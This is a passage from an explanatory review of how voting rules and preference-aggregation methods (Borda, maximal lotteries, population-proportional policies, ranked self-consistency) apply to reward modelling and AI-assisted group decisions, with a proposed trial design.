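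The missing information is which choices came from the same person. A developer can recover some of it by asking each person for several comparisons and keeping them linked. Halpern and colleagues report that two linked comparisons per person are enough in theory to work out the whole mix of preferences in a population, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences are structured. This is a small change to data collection, and it seems worth making even for developers who still plan to fit a single reward model.

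### When outputs can't have independent scores

The Borda theorem lets each output have its own score. A real reward model has to score outputs it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They test it against two requirements:

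- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one output to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow that ranking.

With independent scores, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies the first requirement, because Borda does, and fails the second. With scores that are linear in the features, it can fail both. These numbers, which follow Ge and colleagues' construction, show why:

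| Output | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Sixty per cent of people rank the outputs a > a′ > b > b′ > c′ > c, and 40% rank them c′ > c > b′ > b > a′ > a. Everyone prefers c′ to c. But the best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for the first feature and 0.01 for the second, so c scores 0, slightly above c′ at about −0.003.

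Weights of 1 and 3 would put c′ above c and match the majority's whole ranking. Fitting doesn't produce these weights because they imply that nearly everyone prefers a and b to c, when 40% disagree. The features of c and c′ are so similar that ranking this pair correctly barely improves the fit, while overstating the preference for a and b over c makes it much worse. Because all the pairs share the same two weights, fitting the contested preferences more closely means getting the unanimous one wrong.

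Ge and colleagues prove that the failure affects a wide class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry and the other common ones. Fitting only the majority's choice on each pair restores majority consistency, but any method that uses only these majority choices must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

Their remedy starts from Copeland's rule. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It then puts the output with the most one-to-one victories first, if any of these rankings allows this, and fills later places the same way. This meets both requirements, and a computer can do it fairly quickly for a fixed list of outputs. The organiser only needs to know which preferences are unanimous and which output wins each pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another solution, which also puts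 a Condorcet winner first if there is one. It drops some majority preferences to break cycles, but never a unanimous one.

Micha (2025), in a short paper also titled *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, concludes that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use. The proofs are a weaker reason to do so than they may seem, because they show that the failure can happen on carefully chosen outputs, but not how often it happens in training. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform current methods. Many reward models also learn their features instead of keeping them fixed, though Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the failure to richer models. Still, a reward model can break a guarantee that its voting rule satisfies, so developers should check whether it agrees with people's unanimous comparisons.

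### Keeping a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a small change to the reward model so that it predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. A wide range shows that people disagree about the output, or that the standards they were applying lead to different scores.

They tried this on a public data set in which some people had judged which of two answers was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so for 3.7%, but was no better than guessing at recognising helpful answers.

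Ranking outputs by the low end of their predicted range reduced the figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. This works much like a mild veto, because it penalises outputs that some people strongly dislike. It will also penalise good answers on divisive subjects, so it suits safety questions better than political ones.

### Maximal lotteries

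A maximal lottery assigns each output a probability of being chosen, instead of picking a single winner. The probabilities are set so that an output drawn from the lottery gets, on average, at least as many votes as any other output or mixture of outputs it is compared with. A maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming finds one quickly for a short list of outputs.

Among the 23 voters whose preferences form a cycle, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each candidate a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. Against A, for example, the lottery has a 7/11 chance of picking B, which loses by 1 vote, and a 1/11 chance of picking C, which wins by 7, so the expected margin is zero. Borda elects C, which the lottery picks only 9% of the time.

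If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. If the same lottery is maximal for two separate groups, it remains maximal when they pool their votes. Exact copies don't affect the chances of unrelated outputs, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, no matter how similar they are. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) cites a proof that no other randomized rule satisfies two particular consistency requirements.

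Developers can train a chatbot towards such a lottery without first giving each output a score. Nash learning from human feedback compares the chatbot's outputs with those of other versions of itself, using a model of people's preferences to pick the winner. The goal is a chatbot that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the result is a maximal lottery if there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. This holds even when people are indifferent between outputs, as long as they then choose at random.

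They also trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons from an invented population with the same preferences as in the five-person example. The model trained with RLHF nearly always answered red, the Borda winner, although 60% of the population preferred blue. The model trained by self-play nearly always answered blue. When green was not an option, both methods produced models that chose blue. When the preferences formed an even cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on a single colour.

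This confirms that the theory can describe a real language model's behavior, at least when there are three one-word answers and the people are invented. It doesn't show that real users would prefer a chatbot trained this way.

Maximal lotteries often pick one option with certainty. In the first of the two six-option profiles, a is the Condorcet winner, so the lottery always picks it, and 40% of people always get their last choice. The probabilities can also jump when a single voter changes their ranking. If one of the 23 voters moves B above A, B beats both rivals and its chance rises from 64% to 100%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) studies this sensitivity and proposes choosing the lottery that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible populations. This approach seems sensible when the people who provide the comparisons differ from the people who will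 use the system.

Actual training also uses a penalty, and according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), some of the guarantees hold only for certain forms of it.

### Giving each group its share

A population-proportional policy aims to pick each output about as often as people rank it first. Drawing a random person and adopting their favourite would do this exactly, but pairwise totals don't reveal how many people have each favourite. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore work with an upper limit. If only 40% of people prefer y to some rival, at most 40% can rank y first. An output's limit u is its lowest share of the vote against any rival, and the rule picks each output with probability

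u(y) / (sum of u over all outputs)

In the 23-voter example, the lowest vote counts are 8 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C, which add up to 29.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first places | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Borda winner | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| Population-proportional policy | 28% | 38% | 34% |

Each output's probability is at least its share of first places divided by the sum of the limits. Here that sum is 29/23, so each output gets at least 79% of its share. With two outputs, each probability equals the output's share of first places. A group can still gain by lying, but if it makes up a share w of the population, it can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2.

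The two six-option profiles show how weak the guarantee can become. In both, the limit is 60% for a and 40% for each of the others, so the policy chooses a 23% of the time and each of the others 15%. In the first profile, the 40% of people who rank f first get it only 15% of the time, while the policy chooses b, c, d or e, which nobody ranks first, 62% of the time. In the second profile, f still gets 15%, although nobody ranks it first. Kim and colleagues prove that with m outputs, no method that uses only pairwise totals can guarantee every group more than 2/m of its proportional share.

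Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, because a method that always picks the Condorcet winner gives nothing to groups that prefer another candidate. Kim and colleagues add a setting κ that multiplies each u by exp(κu) before the shares are calculated. When κ is zero, the policy is unchanged. As κ grows, the policy approaches the Minimax rule, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest.

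In a test of the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, RLHF and Nash learning each chose films that people preferred to a random one about 77% of the time, but some films with first-place support had no chance of being picked. At κ = 0, the proportional policy gave every group at least 49% of its share, but people preferred its choices to a random film only 60% of the time. Even at κ = 1, a group that lied under the method raised its favourite's chance by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 under RLHF.

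The results for a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, were less clear. Kim and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a test with ten colours and simulated people, their method's win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for direct preference optimisation, and the worst-served group got only 9% of its share. On more ordinary instructions, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons, the two methods had similar win rates. The gains in proportionality were small for answers aimed at different levels of expertise and larger for answers in different styles. Proportionality is difficult to measure in free text, and no real people judged these answers.

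### When a compromise beats a draw

Both methods can choose an answer at random instead of always giving the same one. Whether this helps depends partly on how much people value their middle choices. In the first six-option profile, for example, an organiser who could see the full ballots might pick option a 60% of the time and option f 40% of the time, or always pick option c, which the majority ranks third and the minority fourth.

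If each step down the ranking lowers an option's value to a person by the same amount, from 1 for a favourite to 0 for a last choice, the two plans are equally good for everyone. The majority can expect 0.6 from either, and the minority 0.4. If people mainly want to avoid their worst options, and so value c more highly than this, the compromise is better for both groups. If they care only about their favourite, the draw is better. We can't tell from the ballots which is the case, and a population-proportional policy doesn't take it into account, because its guarantee depends only on first choices.

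The type of decision often determines whether to compromise or draw at random. For a lasting shared rule such as the school's, a compromise that most people can accept is usually better. Random answers work poorly for factual questions, because if 30% of people believe something false, a proportional policy will repeat it to about 30% of users. They also work poorly for advice about rules or entitlements, where two people who ask the same question should get the same answer.

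Variety is more useful when each output affects only one user and there is no correct answer, as with story ideas or names for a cat. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF can make a chatbot repeat a few high-scoring answers, and that sampling from several models with different preferences can counter this. But if the chatbot can ask users what they want, asking is better than sampling at random, because a random answer matches a particular user's taste only by luck.

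## What have tests of rank-based selection shown?

Researchers have tested ranked ballots by checking whether the winning answer is correct, whether a different group of voters would also have chosen it, and whether it satisfies the people it affects. A voting rule that passes one of these tests can fail another. For example, plurality finds correct answers about as often as other rules, but on contested questions it can do worse than a random draw.

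### Finding correct answers

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Developers can improve accuracy by sampling several responses and keeping the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. This is plurality voting, with each response counting as one vote. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had the model end each response with a ranking of the possible answers. They then combined the rankings using instant runoff, Borda and a reciprocal-rank rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

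This method was tested with ten models on six sets of questions about common sense, school science, algebra, general facts, dates and scrambled words. Each model answered every question eight times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.3 |
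| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| Average of all ten models | 68.3 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 71.0 |

All three ranked rules beat plurality on average for every model. They also did better overall than a reward model, whose picks averaged 68.4%. The largest single gain was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which unscrambled 54.5% of the words under plurality and 67.7% under Borda. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate of the ten models, gained at most half a percentage point, and newer models may gain even less on questions this easy.

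Borda came last among the three ranked rules for every model, though usually by less than a point. Wang and colleagues also tried counting first and second places equally on four of the models, with results from 1.7 points worse than plurality to 0.5 points better. Counting lower places seems to help when a language model votes, but only if they count for clearly less than first places.

One of the common-sense questions asks what people can do if they dance just for fun. The options are A (falling down), B (trip), C (fall down), D (move around) and E (celebrate), and the expected answer is D. The model's eight responses gave these rankings:

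| Number of responses | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A > E > D > C > B |
| 1 | A > D > E > C > B |
| 2 | D > E > A > C > B |
| 2 | E > D > A > C > B |
| 1 | B > D > E > C > A |

Plurality picks A, which has three first-place votes. Instant runoff eliminates C, B and E in turn and elects D over A by five votes to three. D and E tie under both the reciprocal-rank rule and Borda, where each has 24 points to A's 20. Options A and C mean nearly the same thing, but the three responses that rank A first rank C fourth. Language models therefore don't always rank near-copies next to each other, and when they don't, a rule's formal guarantee of independence of clones doesn't apply.

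Every voting method in the main comparison used eight responses per question, so each took roughly eight times as much computation as a single answer. Ranked responses tend to be longer because the model has to weigh the other options, and Wang and colleagues didn't control for this extra length. On the common-sense questions, though, eight ranked responses were more accurate than twelve ordinary ones, so ranking may still be worth the extra text.

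It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the voting rules, because the ordinary and ranked responses came from different prompts with different worked examples. On the general-facts questions, ranked voting beat plurality even when each ballot listed only one answer. All these rules are the same as plurality in that case, so part of the gain there must have another source, possibly the prompt. Accuracy rose further as the ballots grew longer, which suggests that the lower-ranked answers helped too. A cleaner test would count the same ballots under every rule.

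### Comparing rules on the same agents' ballots

In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had ten copies of a model each rank the options in multiple-choice questions. The researchers counted the ballots under plurality, Bucklin, Borda, instant runoff, Minimax and ranked pairs, a Condorcet method that accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle. They did this for eight models on three sets of questions, for a total of 24 comparisons.

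The voting rules hardly differed on average. Over the 24 comparisons, each rule's accuracy was between 61.6% and 61.8%, against 60.1% for one agent's ballot drawn at random. Having several voters mattered more than the choice of rule, and three voters were usually enough to improve accuracy. The rules differed more in individual comparisons. On a set with ten options per question, Borda did better than plurality for Llama-3-8B (24.5% to 22.2%) but worse for GLM-4-9B (34.8% to 36.4%).

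Zhao and colleagues also let an extra agent read all the ballots and decide. It averaged 59.2%, less than a single ballot drawn at random, mainly because some of the smaller models did very badly. GPT-4 used the ballots much better, but even its 82.1% on one set was slightly below the 82.5% it reached under plurality. Counting stakeholders' rankings is therefore probably better than asking a chatbot to make a fair choice from them.

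The researchers then replaced some GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 voters with agents that voted at random. Most rules still performed well until about four of the ten voters were random, and plurality was as robust as more complicated rules. However, plurality was weak at identifying the worst answers because it counts only first choices. Borda and ranked pairs were much better at this, so they are more suitable for removing bad options from a long list.

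Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Kostina et al. (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, combined rankings from three different models at a time in an ethnographic research task, where each model ranked a set of values by priority. The combined rankings scored 8 to 10 points higher on two measures than the average single model. Majority voting and Borda gave almost identical gains.

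Agents can also discuss a question before they decide. In tests on legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that small models (around 8 billion parameters) did better when they voted independently. When they had to reach a consensus, they often adopted the first or dominant view even if it was wrong. Models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better with consensus, so there may be less reason to use secret, independent ballots as models improve.

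None of these voters has a stake in the outcome. When ten copies of a model give different answers to a science question, some of the answers are wrong, and voting helps because the errors partly cancel out. But a pupil and a teacher can disagree about phones without either being mistaken, so there may be no errors to cancel. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest building a benchmark that measures how well a choice represents the voters' preferences.

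### Would another panel choose the same answer?

Even without a correct answer, researchers can check how much the result depends on who happened to vote. The AI conference NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021 by having two panels review the same papers. The panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted ones. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, turn the idea into a way of choosing a voting rule:

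1. Divide the voters into two groups at random.
2. Apply each rule under consideration to the two groups separately.
3. For each rule, count the pairs of candidates that the two results put in opposite orders. A pair that is tied in either result counts as half.
4. Repeat this with new random divisions and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

Suppose equal numbers of people submit the ballots a > b > c, a > c > b and b > c > a, with at least two people submitting each. Nobody ranks c first, so plurality puts it last in both groups in most divisions. Each candidate has the same number of last places, so the result under antiplurality depends on how the voters are divided. On average, the two groups' rankings disagree on at most about 1.3 of the three pairs under plurality and at least 1.5 under antiplurality, so the method chooses plurality.

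Berker and colleagues first tried the method on simulated rankings with a known true order. Rules that gave similar results in both groups tended to come closer to that order. This supports using consistency as a guide when voters are estimating something, such as the quality of a proposal.

On real data, the most consistent rule varied. Averaging reviewers' scores for 119 telescope proposals put 36% of pairs in different orders in the two groups, compared with 41% for using each proposal's highest score and 44% for using its lowest. In another telescope's review, which used rankings, Borda was about as consistent as the best scoring rule the researchers could find. Dropping each proposal's highest and lowest rank before counting made the results less consistent.

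In Formula One seasons from 1991 to 2018, the sport's recent points systems were more consistent than Borda. The researchers also examined 25 American elections that had used instant runoff. In 21 of them, some rule gave the same ranking in both groups in every division they tried. Which rule did so varied between elections, and instant runoff was sometimes the least consistent. None of these data sets contains AI outputs, so an organiser would have to run the method on their own ballots.

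A consistent rule can still be unfair. Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all candidates and all voters alike. This requirement excludes a rule that always elects the same candidate, but it doesn't protect minorities. If 600 people rank X > Y > Z and 400 rank Z > Y > X, plurality and Borda elect X in both halves of nearly every split, and 400 people get their last choice each time. Dividing a panel also can't show who is missing from it. If a school's panel includes no pupils, its two halves may agree perfectly about a phone rule that pupils would reject.

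When the ballots determine the rule, voters who move a candidate up on their ballots may cause the method to switch to a rule that ranks that candidate lower. Berker and colleagues found that such reversals are rare in practice. Organisers should publish the list of rules before they see the ballots.

Chooi and colleagues used AI-written statements and simulated voters to measure something closer to fairness. They tested each rule's winner against the veto core, which protects minorities in proportion to their size, and calculated how far its conditions would have to be relaxed for the winner to pass. Among the standard rules, Borda needed the least relaxation, followed by Schulze, instant runoff and plurality. Plurality did worse than picking one of the 100 statements at random. The standard rules ranked in the same order on real ballots from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data.

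Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite, with Borda the weakest of the ranked rules. The difference makes sense, because a statement that many people rank second is often a good compromise, but a model's frequent second choice is often just a plausible mistake.

### Lark's simulated stakeholders

*Lark* is the most direct test of using stakeholders' rankings to choose among AI-written plans. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, writes and revises a set of strategies over five rounds, and simulated stakeholders rank them in each round. With k strategies and m stakeholders, the score of strategy x is

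B(x) = w1·(k − rank1(x)) + … + wm·(k − rankm(x))

where rankj(x) is the place stakeholder j gives the strategy, and wj is that stakeholder's influence. The weights add up to 1, and if they are equal, the rule is an ordinary Borda count.

The weights can easily decide the result. In the earlier example, three people rank X > Y > Z and two rank Y > Z > X, so Borda elects Y by 7 points to 6. X wins instead if each of its three supporters has over a third more weight than each of the other two. *Lark*'s developers do not say who set the weights or what they were, which is a serious omission for a system meant to represent stakeholders.

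The system also reduces the score of strategies that exceed a target length:

R(x) = B(x)·(1 − λ·e)

Here e is the fraction by which the strategy exceeds the target length, or zero if it does not, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.5, a strategy that would otherwise win by 7 points to 6 loses if it is 30% over the target and its rival is within it. Shorter text costs less, but stakeholders might reasonably prefer a longer plan that deals with their problem.

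The test used 30 invented scenarios, including clinical decisions and choosing sites for infrastructure. It compared the full *Lark* system with nine language models and with four versions of *Lark* that each lacked one part. Two judges, both running the model gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers out of 50 for coverage of stakeholders' concerns, feasibility, detail, respect for constraints and clarity. The judges were not told which system had written which answer.

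| System | Average score out of 50 | Average place among 14 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lark* | 29.4 | 2.55 | $0.016 |
| o3 | 28.8 | 4.30 | $0.016 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 27.9 | 4.40 | $0.006 |
| *Lark* with averaging instead of Borda | 27.0 | 6.55 | $0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 23.7 | 10.60 | $0.002 |

*Lark*'s lead over o3 and Qwen3-Next could be due to chance. Its lead over the version without Borda is much more reliable, at 2.4 points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.1. Removing other parts of the system lowered its score more, by 3.4 points for the step that revises strategies and 3.5 for the steps that copy and specialise them.

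The Borda count seems to have helped, but it was compared with simple averaging, not with another voting rule. The judges measured the quality of the writing and planning, not whether anyone was satisfied. A strategy could get full marks for discussing every group's concerns and still leave one group much worse off. To find that out, the researchers would have had to ask at least the simulated stakeholders, and preferably real ones, about the final plan.

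### What real people have judged

There appears to be no published trial in which real stakeholders judged the winners that two or more voting rules chose from the same AI outputs. The Habermas Machine trial compared machine-written statements with human-written ones, CoVal's follow-up study tested predictions of people's rankings, and the comparison of acceptability rules on CoVal's ballots did not include anyone's opinions of the results.

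The nearest trial, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), compared three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the participant discussed the budget directly with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

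Most people preferred to speak for themselves, and they preferred being represented by an agent over letting the single system decide. On average, representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. An AI writer produced the final budget in all three cases and nobody voted, so the trial can't help in choosing a voting rule. It suggests, though, that how people take part affects how they rate a result.

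Simulations that Anthis and colleagues ran before the trial give a reason to be cautious about *Lark*'s approach. AI agents played the part of people in 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. These simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers had to change the task to dividing a fixed budget before disagreements lasted.

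In nearly 6,000 further simulated discussions, people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Counting ballots avoids these particular advantages, because a ranking counts the same however long its author argues.

### A test that could separate the rules

A better trial would let real groups vote on real decisions, then ask people who had not voted to judge the winners. Schools that need a phone rule would be suitable. For each decision, the trial could work like this:

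1. The organiser recruits 40 people affected by the decision, including enough from each group concerned, and randomly assigns 20 to vote and 20 to judge. The judges don't see the drafts until the votes are in.
2. An AI system writes six clearly different drafts. The organiser adds the current rule, any drafts the voters propose, and a near-copy of one draft chosen at random.
3. The voters rank the whole list. They can mark drafts as "equally good" or "can't judge", and they draw a line below the drafts they accept. They know in advance what will happen if no draft wins.
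4. The organiser counts the same ballots under plurality, Borda, Split Cycle, and a version of Borda that first removes drafts with the disapproval Smith set. The organiser has already published how each rule treats ties.
5. The organiser deletes the near-copy from the ballots and counts them again.
6. The judges read the winning drafts in random order, without knowing which rule chose which. They rate each one for satisfaction and fairness, and say whether they could accept it.
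7. The school adopts one of the winning drafts at random. After a term, voters and judges rate it again.

Separate judges are needed, since voters may like a draft simply because they helped choose it. Choosing at random which winning draft a school adopts makes it possible to compare the drafts' effects, since schools would otherwise tend to adopt whichever draft already looked most popular. Schools would have to agree to this beforehand, and they should be able to exclude unlawful or unsafe drafts.

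The recount in step 5 shows how much a near-copy changes each rule's result without anyone having to vote twice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses instant runoff for its jury of reward models because that rule is independent of clones. But real voters may not always rank near-copies together, and the recount would show whether that matters. It can't show whether seeing a near-copy changes how people judge the other drafts, so some groups should vote on a list without one.

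Each way of combining the judges' opinions into an outcome measure favours a particular kind of voting rule. Asking which winner most judges prefer favours Condorcet methods, averaging the places the judges give each draft favours Borda, and counting how many judges reject a draft favours rules with a veto. The organiser should choose the main measure before the trial, based on the purpose of the decision, and report the others as well. For a phone rule that everyone has to follow, the number of judges who can't accept it seems the best main measure. The organiser should also report results for the least satisfied group separately, because a good average can hide a serious problem for a few pupils.

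Only decisions where two rules choose different drafts can show which rule is better. Suppose one rule's choice does better with the judges in 65% of those decisions. A trial would need about 85 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rules disagree a quarter of the time, that takes about 340 decisions in total. At four decisions per group, the trial would need 85 groups of 20, or 1,700 voters, and as many judges. It would need somewhat more if results within a group are closely related. This would be a large trial, but smaller than the Habermas Machine study.

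If the judges rate the winners about equally, organisers can reasonably choose the rule that is easiest to explain and hardest to manipulate.
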